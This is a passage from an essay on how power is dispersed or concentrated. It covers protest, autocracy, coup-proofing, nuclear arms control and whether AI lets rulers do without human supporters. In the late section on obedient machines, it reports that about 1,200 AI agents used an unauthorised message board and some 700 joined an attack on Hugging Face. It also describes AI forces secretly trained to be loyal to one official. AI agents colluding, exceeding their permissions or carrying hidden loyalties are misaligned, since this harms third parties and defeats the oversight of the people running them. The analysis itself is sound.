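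Dahl and colleagues found that campaigns had a detectable effect on the chance of a transition only from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, when they made one more likely. The effect was largest just before 2000. To see how much this pattern depended on a few famous cases, the researchers changed some outcomes at random. The peak flattened noticeably only after they turned more than 20 successes from the best years into failures. The recent decline is less secure, since about ten more successes after 2010 would have removed much of it.

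For most of the twentieth century, mass campaigns made rulers more likely to lose power but did not make democracy more likely. People could often remove a dictator, but another might take his place. Since about 2010, campaigns have no longer been linked to the fall of rulers either.

Dahl and colleagues could not explain these changes by where the campaigns took place, what the movements were like or how governments repressed them. They suspect that the international climate and the incentives of rulers and elites have changed. The events of 1989 fit this suggestion. Once the Soviet Union had made clear that it would not send troops to save its allies in eastern Europe, people there had more reason to protest and their governments were less likely to survive. A statistical model could easily attribute some of the effect of Moscow's decision to the protests.

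### Rulers with and without institutions

Protesters need people inside a regime to change sides, but some dictators have nobody around them with enough independent standing to do so. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) compared two kinds of autocracy in *The Personalist Penalty*. In a personalist autocracy, such as Mobutu's Zaire, one ruler or a small elite holds power without much restraint. In an institutionalised autocracy, a party, an army or a legislature limits the ruler's power, as in Mexico under its long-ruling party, the PRI.

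Between 1961 and 2010, the economies of democracies grew by an average of 2.4 per cent a year, those of institutionalised autocracies by 2.31 per cent and those of personalist autocracies by 1.37 per cent. An extra percentage point of growth a year for fifty years makes a country 64 per cent richer than it would otherwise have been.

Averages like these may reflect other differences between countries, so Blattman and colleagues compared each country with itself under different regimes. They controlled for worldwide shocks and, because regimes often change during slumps, for income in the previous four years. On one measure of how far a ruler had consolidated power, a move from democracy to personal rule was associated with a loss of about 1 per cent of income in the first year. Institutionalised autocracies did about as well as democracies.

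The result is less solid than the averages suggest, because the penalty for personal rule was statistically significant in only three of the seven main comparisons. The six measures of personal rule often conflict, even on whether Mao was a personalist ruler, so the penalty may be fragile or some of the measures may be bad. The causal claim also assumes that regime changes did not coincide with other economic shocks that earlier income does not reveal. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* uses data going back to 1789 and gives the result some independent support. It suggests that single-party autocracies have grown faster than personalist ones, and that growth has been higher where the party was more institutionalised.

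Investors may be part of the reason, since on the measure of consolidated power, private investment was lower under personal rule but public investment was not. Investors, like the captains on Myerson's council, have more reason to trust a ruler if somebody can punish him for cheating. On a different measure, which counts the bodies able to veto a decision, personalist regimes had lower school enrolment, more child deaths and more civil war. But a party strong enough to restrain its leader may protect investors and still imprison its critics, so we can infer little from these results about how free people are.

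A ruler who fears his army may create other armed forces to balance it, such as a presidential guard, a militarised police or a militia. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* notes that nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, so rulers have good reason to try counterbalancing.

In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) combined data on security forces in many countries with sixteen case studies and found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed where rulers had counterbalanced the army with rival forces. De Bruin found that this was mainly because some soldiers had a reason to fight back, and less because plotters could not coordinate across the forces. A presidential guard, for instance, may expect the army to disband it if the president falls.

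Counterbalancing does not discourage people from attempting coups. Regular officers resent the new forces, and according to Hamilton College, one of De Bruin's earlier papers found that the policy often provoked the coups it was meant to prevent. *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (De Bruin 2020) adds that it can turn a coup into a civil war, because armed units that resist may keep fighting. In Sudan, for example, Omar al-Bashir built up the Rapid Support Forces partly to protect himself from the army. In 2019 they joined the army in overthrowing him, and in 2023 the two forces went to war with each other.

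It is hard to tell how much of this is due to counterbalancing. Rulers probably divide their forces when they already expect a coup, which would make the policy look more likely to provoke coups than it is. A failed coup may also make it easier to divide the forces afterwards, a possibility that *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) discusses. If so, researchers who don't carefully track which came first will find divided forces and failed coups together even where the division did nothing to defeat the plotters.

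Dividing an army in this way disperses weapons but gives nobody a lawful means of restraining the ruler. The rival forces also have no common body for resolving disputes, so when he falls they may have no way to settle them except by force.

### Decentralisation within states

Many governments have moved power from the capital to provinces and towns in the hope of governing better. In *The Architecture of Government*, the political scientist Daniel Treisman examined the usual arguments for and against this. He concluded that many of them could hold in particular cases but that none was likely to hold in general. For example, central governments often adopt different policies for different places, which weakens the common argument that local governments can suit their policies to local needs. Treisman also could not identify observable conditions under which the benefits of local self-government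 would outweigh the harm.

In a separate paper, Treisman tested seven arguments about decentralisation using data on up to 166 countries. Countries with more tiers of government tended to have more perceived corruption and to provide public healthcare and infrastructure less effectively. Countries with smaller jurisdictions also tended to have more perceived corruption, although some economists had expected competition for investment to make small local governments behave better.

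Adding tiers of officials can do harm even if the officials are no greedier. Suppose 120 carts a day would use a free road, and each penny of toll keeps one cart away. A single official who pockets the toll will charge 60 pence and collect 3,600 pence from the remaining 60 carts. If a town official and a provincial official set separate tolls, each will charge 40 pence, because neither cares about the revenue the other loses when carts stay away. Only 40 carts come, each paying 80 pence, and the officials collect 3,200 pence between them, so the carters and the officials are all worse off. The carters would be better off than under either arrangement if the second official could veto the first one's toll but not add his own.

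Treisman's comparisons do not prove that extra tiers cause bad government. A large or divided country may need more tiers and also be harder to govern, and perceived corruption depends partly on what people expect of officials. Researchers can get clearer answers to narrower questions, as Lipscomb and Mobarak did with river pollution in Brazil.

William Riker argued in 1964 that a federation works better if strong national parties hold it together. *Decentralization and Political Institutions* found evidence consistent with this in developing and formerly communist countries, where strong parties significantly improved the effect of fiscal decentralisation on growth, the quality of government and public goods. A mayor who hopes for a career in a national party has some reason to care how local decisions affect people elsewhere. Putting local authorities under higher-level governments also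 improved the effect on growth and the quality of government, but the results for public goods varied by type.

### Parties as intermediate bodies

Riley thought associations could undermine democracy in countries that had no well-established parties. Parties also seem to make autocracies grow faster and decentralisation work better. Unlike a choir or a chess club, a party has members in many places and leaders who want to govern all of them. It can connect local groups with one another and with the centre, and its reputation can suffer if one of its branches behaves badly. This supports Burke's view of parties more than the idea that any lively associational life is enough.

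The evidence on protest fits less well, but Chenoweth thinks organisation and leadership are probably as important to a movement as the size of its crowds.

Nobody has shown that a country would gain these benefits by building stronger parties. Strong parties may be more common where politics is already orderly. The Nazi Party was itself well organised, with 850,000 members by January 1933 and local branches in more than a thousand places.

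## Nuclear technology as a test of the three arrangements

Nuclear weapons are the one dangerous technology for which people have seriously proposed all three arrangements. In 1946 the United States proposed that a single international authority own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, but governments never created it. Since the late 1960s coalitions of states have tried to stop the weapons from spreading. Nine states now have them, and some scholars have argued that war would be less likely if a few more states did.

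### One owner for the world's uranium

The hardest part of making a nuclear bomb is getting the material. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the kind that can sustain an explosion, and bomb-makers usually raise that share to about 90 per cent in an enrichment plant. They can instead use plutonium, which forms inside reactors and which chemists can separate from the used fuel. A country with a civil nuclear industry may therefore already have much of what it needs for a weapon.

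Consultants to the US State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspectors alone could not police such an industry. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. Nations would keep their power stations and most research under licence.

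Ownership by the Authority would have made inspection easier, because any uranium mine it did not run would have broken the rules. If countries may mine uranium for their own reactors, an inspector who finds a mine must work out what the uranium is for.

The consultants also planned for the Authority's collapse. It would spread its plants among many countries, so that if governments seized the plants on their soil, no country would gain a large lead over the others. The plan gave less protection against the Authority itself. The Authority was to have the best experts and the sole right to study atomic explosives, so a government that distrusted the Authority's staff would have had few people able to check their work.

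President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the Authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such a punishment, and Baruch wanted to end this veto in atomic matters. He argued that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, which left no time for long debates.

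### Who had to move first

Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system of control was working. An early step was a survey of the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that the Americans could have learned what they wanted from the survey and then abandoned the plan. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

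Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, destroy all stocks within three months. They would only then consider how to make sure everyone obeyed, according to OSTI, a US government history. Since only the United States had any bombs, it would have disarmed before anybody could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

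Each government was asking the other to give up its main protection first. Either step would have been hard to reverse, because a rival that had learned where the uranium deposits were would still know, and a dismantled arsenal takes time to rebuild. Zaidi and Dafoe add that inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed secret Soviet sites to a country that could bomb them.

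Much of the public argument was about the veto. Critics including Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind the original report, thought Baruch had chosen the wrong issue. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious sanction would be a threat of war, and the other powers could make that threat without the Security Council's permission. Removing the veto would therefore have gained the United States little, though the Soviet Union had good reason to value it. Kihss (1946) reported in the *New York Herald Tribune* that the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with only the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan got no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

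A better plan would probably have failed too. In August 1945, Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes Soviet documents showing that he later approved a proposal for permanent inspection, but wanted it inside the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw no urgent need to give it up. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

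The problem may go beyond these two governments. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology when they had no ready substitute for it.

### A treaty between unequal states

Britain, France and China had also tested bombs by the end of 1964. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, was an attempt to prevent this.

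The treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a bomb before 1967. They promise not to help others get one, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and members able to help have promised to do so.

The treaty avoided the dispute that had divided Baruch and Gromyko because it did not require either superpower to disarm first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons. Many smaller states joined because they feared a neighbour's bomb more than they wanted their own, and inspection gave them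 some assurance that the neighbour was keeping its promise.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections. Governments declare their nuclear material and the design of their plants, and inspectors check these declarations by measuring the material and examining the plants. They also leave cameras and seals behind. According to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in one recent year, at over 1,400 facilities, or about ten days for each.

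At first the agency's inspectors concentrated on what governments had declared. Iraq used this weakness to run a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered after its defeat in 1991. The agency then drew up an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and test dust for traces of nuclear work, but only in countries that accept it. The agency cannot punish a country itself, but its board can report one to the Security Council, where the five permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

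### Suppliers who agreed not to undercut each other

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. India had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors had no general right to check its nuclear industry. But other countries could decide what to sell it.

A supplier that refused a doubtful sale on its own would lose the business to a rival, much as merchants who joined an embargo lost trade to those who ignored it. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan therefore began meeting in London in 1975, and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France took part although it did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, so states could cooperate on exports without agreeing about everything else.

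The guidelines they published in 1978 listed equipment and materials that members would sell only if the buyer promised not to use them for explosives, accepted inspection of them and protected them from theft. Members were to be especially careful about selling enrichment plants and the reprocessing plants that separate plutonium. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, they agreed to require inspection of all the buyer's nuclear activities and extended the controls to goods that also have ordinary industrial uses.

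The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no court or inspectors. Its members decide by consensus, and each government enforces the guidelines through its own export licences. This makes a coalition among rivals easier to form but leaves it weak against its strongest members. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from the rule on full inspection, although the group had been created in response to India's 1974 nuclear test.

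The suppliers only partly controlled Pakistan's access to nuclear technology. Under American pressure, France abandoned the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan in 1978. But Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had already taken designs for enrichment centrifuges from the Netherlands, and Pakistan bought many of the parts from European firms. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

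### Nine states, and a treaty in trouble

Nine states had nuclear weapons in January 2025, far fewer than Kennedy had feared. They held 12,241 warheads, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

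The coalitions do not deserve all the credit. A bomb is expensive, and countries such as West Germany and Japan had American protection. Kennedy also had reason to choose a high number, since he was giving a warning and wanted a treaty. But inspection and export controls probably made some difference, because they slowed secret programmes and made them easier to detect.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty allows a member to leave at three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, so a country can build up a civil nuclear industry as a member and then leave.

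Iran is now the most serious case. The United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that inspectors had not returned to those sites by November 2026. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent at the time of the attack. With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's usual measure, and the agency no longer knows where it is. This is not evidence that Iran has diverted the uranium, but inspections are needed to detect whether it has.

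Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, with Russia and China voting against. The lawmaker who announced the bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty said that membership brought Iran "nothing but losses". Other governments may also wonder how much inspection protects them if nuclear-armed states can bomb the inspected sites.

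The members' review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence about Iran that Iran would not accept. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that each of the three conferences broke down over a single regional issue, and thinks review conferences should not focus on such issues. That would make it easier to agree on a text but leave the hardest cases for others to resolve. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, which makes the promise to work towards disarmament harder to believe.

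### Whether more bombs would mean more peace

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued for dispersal in a 1981 paper, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better*. He wrote that leaders start conventional wars because they hope to win with bearable losses, and that they cannot hope for this against a country that might destroy several of their cities, even if they are likely to win every battle.

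Even a small chance of retaliation can deter an attack. If an attacker values a province at 10 and one of his own cities at 1,000, he should leave the province alone once the chance of losing the city exceeds 1 per cent. A small country therefore needs only a few bombs that would survive a first strike. It can then resist a much larger country without allies, which none of the river villages could do. Waltz wanted the weapons to spread slowly, so that new owners had time to learn caution.

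Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, replied that Waltz treated each state as one careful person. In practice, military organisations look after the weapons, and they have their own routines and rivalries, as well as mistakes they want to hide. Officers may favour attacking a rival state before it has a bomb, or neglect the expensive work of making their own weapons hard to destroy.

One of Sagan's examples comes from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring fault set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters, believing war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

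Waltz answered that small arsenals are easier to look after, and that no accident had caused a nuclear war. The second point is weaker than it sounds, because several decades without an accidental explosion are compatible with a serious risk. Nobody knows the real figure, but if each nuclear-armed state had a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of setting off a bomb by accident, the chance of at least one explosion in fifty years would be 36 per cent with nine such states and 71 per cent with 25.

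India and Pakistan provide some evidence for both Waltz and Sagan. They fought a limited war in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear bombs, which is a problem for Waltz's argument, although neither side escalated. In 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed missile into Pakistan, the kind of accident Sagan might have expected, but Pakistan did not retaliate, which may support Waltz.

Dispersing bombs among states also does little to disperse power inside them. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

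### Uranium, chips and copied files

The supplier coalition had three physical advantages. Few countries could make the equipment, inspectors could detect and weigh the materials, and most of the plants were large. These advantages apply only partly to AI. Its main ingredients include specialised chips and the algorithms for training a model on them. Training produces a file of numbers called the model's weights, which anyone with enough chips can run.

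| | Few suppliers | Detectable | Needs a large site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb material | Yes, though more than in 1975 | Yes | Usually, but centrifuge plants can be small |
| Advanced AI chips | Yes | In large data centres, but hardly when smuggled | Yes, to train the largest models |
| Model weights | Only while the developer keeps them secret | Hardly | No, but running them takes chips |
| Algorithms | No | No | No |

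Chips are AI's closest match to highly enriched uranium. According to CyberScoop, only a handful of companies build the computing hardware that the best models require, whereas data and algorithms are essentially impossible to control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), one of several plans for international control of AI, therefore includes ways to find existing chips and monitor them. But chips are not radioactive. They also have far more legitimate uses than highly enriched uranium, so an inspector who finds a large data centre still has to find out what its owner is doing with it.

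Model weights are a worse match for nuclear material. An auditor can notice that 25 kilograms of uranium are missing, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. Some companies also publish their weights, and no group of suppliers can recall them after that.

Better algorithms could weaken even the control of chips. If they halved the computing needed for a given result every year, a job that takes 100,000 chips today would take 3,125 in five years and fall below a limit set for today's data centres. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen comparably.

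*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) and Hatz draw different conclusions from such contrasts. *Silicon Sovereigns* calls the nuclear analogy well-worn and objects that nuclear energy is a well-defined set of techniques using specific materials found only in some places. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, defends the comparison because it can also show which policies will not transfer. The two positions are compatible, since the comparison supports trying to control chips but gives little reason to expect the same methods to contain weights or algorithms.

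Zaidi and Dafoe identify a difference between nuclear weapons and AI that matters as much as the supply chain. Once a country can reliably retaliate, more bombs add little to its security. That helped the superpowers accept limits, and it is why Waltz thought a small arsenal would be enough. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops being worth having. If there is none, the leading country has less reason to accept a limit, and a country with a modest AI system may be unable to deter one with a much better system.

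## Whether AI lets rulers do without supporters

Viscount Dorte could refuse to join a massacre because the French king governed through men like him. Myerson's captains could bring down a ruler who cheated them because he needed them for the next battle, and Bruges made concessions to foreign merchants because it wanted their trade. Each ruler needed something that other people could withhold. Some researchers worry that artificial intelligence will do so much of the fighting, governing and producing that rulers will no longer need people for it.

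### The argument from lost leverage

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, which Rose Hadshar wrote for an organisation that gives career advice, makes the case at length. Its core has five steps:

1. Rulers have needed many people to fight, administer and produce for them.
2. These people could refuse, work slowly or leave, so rulers had to keep enough of them content.
3. AI systems may become able to do most of this work, and may do it without refusing.
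4. A ruler who controlled such systems would lose little if people refused, and would have less reason to keep them content.
5. Groups that get their strength from refusing together, such as trade unions, would lose it however well organised they were.

Earlier machines mostly shifted power between groups that rulers needed. The printing press helped city merchants at the expense of the Church, and factories helped capitalists at the expense of landowners. AI could replace many kinds of work at once, which might leave displaced people with no other work that rulers need them for. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Anyone who runs an organization that large has to persuade the staff that what it does is at least acceptable.

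Taxes are part of the argument too. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a selfish reason to want them healthy and educated. That reason would weaken if AI companies paid most of the taxes. Elections might continue, but 80,000 Hours thinks events could move too fast for a vote every few years to have much influence.

Oil is the closest tested parallel to AI. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008) studied governments with income from natural resources or foreign aid, which requires little work from citizens. When mass movements threatened these governments, they tended to become more authoritarian and restrict freedoms that help people organise, such as a free press. Governments without such income tended to become more democratic under the same threat. The theory predicts this harm where rulers already depend on few people,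 which is consistent with Norway staying democratic after it found oil, since it had long been a settled democracy. Oil states still need soldiers and officials, so the parallel covers only the part of the argument about taxes.

Hadshar has also written with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden about how a small group might use AI to seize a state. A few battalions have sometimes been enough to do this, provided the other units stayed in their barracks. But soldiers in those other units decide whether to intervene partly by guessing what everyone else will do, and a plot can collapse if they guess that it will fail. AI forces might not have to guess, because they could all side with the plotters if their designers had made them obey one official instead of the law, if somebody had secretly trained them to be loyal to him, or if an attacker had hacked them. As long as an army keeps large human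 units, though, plotters need those units to stand aside.

### Selectorate theory

In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) connect the number of supporters a ruler needs with how he treats everybody else. In their theory, the selectorate, *S*, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, *W*, is the smallest number of them whose support keeps the leader in power. In a modern democracy, *S* is the electorate and *W* depends on the voting rules. In a one-party state, *S* might be the party's members and *W* a few dozen generals and officials.

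A leader can spend money on public goods, such as national defence or the rule of law, which benefit everyone. He can also spend it on private goods, such as bribes and monopolies, which go only to his supporters. He keeps whatever is left. The more supporters he needs, the more people he has to divide the private goods among, while a public good is worth the same to each person however many share it.

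Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe a leader with $1,000, which would pay for a public good worth $20 to each person. If he needs 100 supporters, he can offer each only $10 in cash, so they prefer the public good. If he needs ten, he can offer each $100, and they prefer the cash.

In this example, cash becomes the better offer when the leader needs fewer than 50 supporters. Suppose his 100 supporters are 60 soldiers, 30 officials and 10 commanders. If drones replace 40 of the soldiers, 60 supporters remain. Cash would give them less than $17 each, so they still prefer the public good. If software then replaces 20 of the officials, the leader can give the remaining 40 supporters $25 each, so he drops the public good. In a country of 10,000 people, those supporters gain $200 between them and everyone else loses $199,200. Real governments mix the two kinds of spending, so the change would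 be less sudden. Still, the first rounds of automation may do little harm and give little warning of the harm from later rounds.

The result also depends on what public goods cost. If AI lets the leader provide the same good for $200, his 40 supporters would rather have it than another $5 each. He would drop it only if he needed fewer than ten supporters. 80,000 Hours accepts that AI might make most people very rich even if a handful of others held all the power. Most people would stay rich only as long as those few allowed it.

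Supporters are more loyal when the selectorate is large relative to the coalition. A supporter who helps a challenger take power may lose his place, because the new leader may prefer other people. In the model, his chance of keeping it is *W*/*S*, the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. Suppose a place in the coalition is worth $100 in future rewards. If the coalition is half of the selectorate, a supporter who changes sides gives up $50 on average. If it is a hundredth, he gives up $99, and a challenger has to offer him that much more at the start. A leader can therefore keep supporters with small rewards if he needs only a few of them and can easily replace them.

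Automation could reduce the number of supporters a ruler needs without making them easy to replace. Suppose a ruler needs ten engineers to run his AI systems and only twelve people in the country can do the job. An engineer who defects to a challenger then has a five in six chance of being among the ten the challenger needs, so on average he gives up only about $17 of every $100 in pay. These engineers could therefore demand a large share of the revenue. A ruler who wanted to avoid this would prefer systems that almost anyone could operate.

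Supporters also have reason to resist automation while the ruler still needs them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that members of a coalition usually oppose shrinking it because any of them might be removed, so a leader who wants to shrink it has to surprise them. In July 1979, six days after becoming president of Iraq, Saddam Hussein called the country's leading officials to a meeting and announced that he had discovered a plot. He named 68 of those present, whom guards then took out, and had 22 of them executed. A ruler who bought drones would not need such a purge, and his soldiers might even welcome machines that took over the most dangerous work.

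### What the data show about small coalitions

The effect of *W* is difficult to separate from that of democracy in general. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) estimated *W* partly from existing ratings of democracy, so the two rose and fell together. The book said it had allowed for democracy and found that *W* still had large effects. Clarke and Stone (2008), in "Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival", showed that the book's method credited *W* with everything it shared with democracy, as if democracy had been left out. When they included democracy properly, 33 of the 70 results either lost statistical significance or became significant in the opposite direction. The book had credited the largest coalitions with nearly 13.5 extra years of life expectancy, which Clarke and Stone found to be more than four times too high.

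Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the statistical criticism but not the conclusion. In their new tests, *W* had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, built a better measure of *W*, which generally explained government policy better than eight standard measures of regime type. This is reasonable support for the theory, although it comes from the people who developed it. None of the rulers in these data could do without human soldiers, so applying the theory to AI goes well beyond the evidence.

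Rulers supported by few social groups have tended to be less secure. *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) summarises research on regimes between 1789 and 2020. An otherwise average regime supported by only one social group had about a 10 per cent chance of breaking down in the following year, compared with less than 4 per cent for one supported by ten or more. Support from more groups seemed to reduce the danger from popular uprisings but not from military coups. Regimes with very small coalitions often collapsed when a group of insiders withdrew its support.

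This gives rulers a reason not to shrink their coalitions, but it may also tempt them to replace the insiders with machines. Whether that would make rulers safer depends on what the machines do.

### Obedient machines, and obedient to whom

AI systems do not yet reliably obey the people who run them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 80,000 Hours points out that a would-be dictator might hesitate to rely on such systems in case they turned on him.

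But this kind of disobedience gives nobody else any leverage. Dorte refused the king's order to do harm, whereas OpenAI's agents did harm without being ordered to. Subjects would gain something like Dorte's protection only if developers trained AI systems to refuse unlawful orders and the ruler could not have those systems retrained.

Even if developers make AI obedient, it may not obey the person who thinks he commands it. A president who replaced his soldiers with AI systems would have fewer people to fear, but each of them might be more dangerous to him. He might come to depend on the company that trained the systems, which could have given them a secret loyalty that his own experts failed to find.

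Human soldiers differ from one another, so a doubtful order may split an army. A thousand copies of one AI model are much more likely to make the same decision. If the model had sound rules about unlawful orders, all the copies would refuse without having to coordinate, but if somebody had tampered with the model, there might be no loyal units left to resist.

### The people that owners still need

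Even a ruler with no human soldiers would need other people's cooperation to run powerful AI systems. The systems need chips. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. The ruler would also need electricity and, unless already rich enough, income from customers.

Some of these suppliers can act faster than others. A power company can cut off a data centre in minutes, unless the data centre has its own generators. A chip maker can refuse to sell more chips, but those already installed will keep working for years. Its refusal would hardly matter in a coup that lasted a weekend, but it could seriously weaken a regime that had to replace its hardware and keep up with foreign rivals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic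 countries, partly so that nobody controls the whole supply chain.

In selectorate theory, the chip makers would belong to the winning coalition and be very hard to replace. They could therefore bargain for a great deal but, like Myerson's captains, perhaps only for themselves. If a ruler needs three companies instead of a million soldiers and officials, his power still has limits, but most people no longer have a part in setting them.

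AI has not yet let rulers do without supporters. 80,000 Hours notes that no company earns as much as 1 per cent of the world's income. Employment figures do not show a general collapse in demand for workers, though some studies find that young people in the jobs most exposed to AI are doing worse. These figures are an imperfect guide to leverage, because workers may keep their jobs and still lose their bargaining power if their employer could hand the work to AI as soon as they went on strike. A few dozen technicians whom nobody can replace may also have more leverage than all the workers in a factory.

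Widespread AI use is just as hard to interpret. More than a billion people use AI, which gives them abilities that only experts used to have. But most of them use it through a few companies, and 80,000 Hours points out that companies already run some models internally without releasing them. Wide use disperses the power to do things, but it disperses power over people much less if those companies can withdraw the service or keep the best systems to themselves.

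*All Watched Over*, an essay by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, compares today's AI systems with the expensive mainframes of the 1960s. In the 1970s, hobbyists who hoped small, cheap machines would free people from mainframes helped create the personal computer. Barak sees AI moving in the other direction, since developers have made it more capable by using ever more chips, data and power. He worries that the few who can afford the largest systems may capture all the value those systems create, but he thinks people and legislators can still choose to reject concentrated control.

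### AI as a way to organise

AI might also help people act together. Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and his neighbours could agree on a price for the pollution, without a regulator, if bargaining were cheap and easy. It seldom is, because somebody has to find everyone affected, negotiate with them and enforce the result.

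Krier thinks agents could do most of this for almost nothing. If a child has asthma, a parent's agent could ask delivery lorries for a fee to enter the street, and each lorry's agent would either pay or choose another route. If a factory wanted to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately form a coalition, which Krier calls a digital union, and name a single price.

He believes such a coalition would instantly solve the collective action problem, but its effect on the two kinds of problem would differ. Agents could help a lot with coordination. In the river example, each village's agent could promise to refuse the levy on the condition that at least seven villages sign the same promise. If the promises are binding, no village risks refusing alone.

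Free-riding is harder to stop. Olson's 5,000 carters needed £1,000 for a campaign that would save each of them £2. Their agents could draw up an agreement that each carter pays 20 pence, binding only if all 5,000 sign. Each carter then has a reason to sign, because refusing would cost him the £2 saving. But one stubborn carter can block the campaign, as one deputy could block a law in Poland. If 4,500 signatures are enough, each signer's share is about 22 pence, and a carter who expects enough others to sign can pay nothing and still save £2. Krier proposes charging people who hold out for absurd prices, but somebody would need the authority to collect the charges.

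The factory could use an agent too, which could make 10,000 separate offers and buy off just enough residents to break the coalition. Rulers have long used divide and rule, but until now they have had to find out for themselves whom to bribe and how little each person would accept.

A more basic difficulty is that people can bargain only if they have something to withhold. Krier's residents can name a price because the law gives them a right to clean air, or at least a right to object, and he accepts that the state has to enforce whatever they agree. He also accepts that rulers can break their promises, because nobody has the power to enforce them. He answers that agents would put bargains on public record, which would make theft more obvious, and that automated audits would make corruption harder to hide. But the victims in Cason and Mui's experiments could see who had robbed them and still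 needed somebody else's help to resist.

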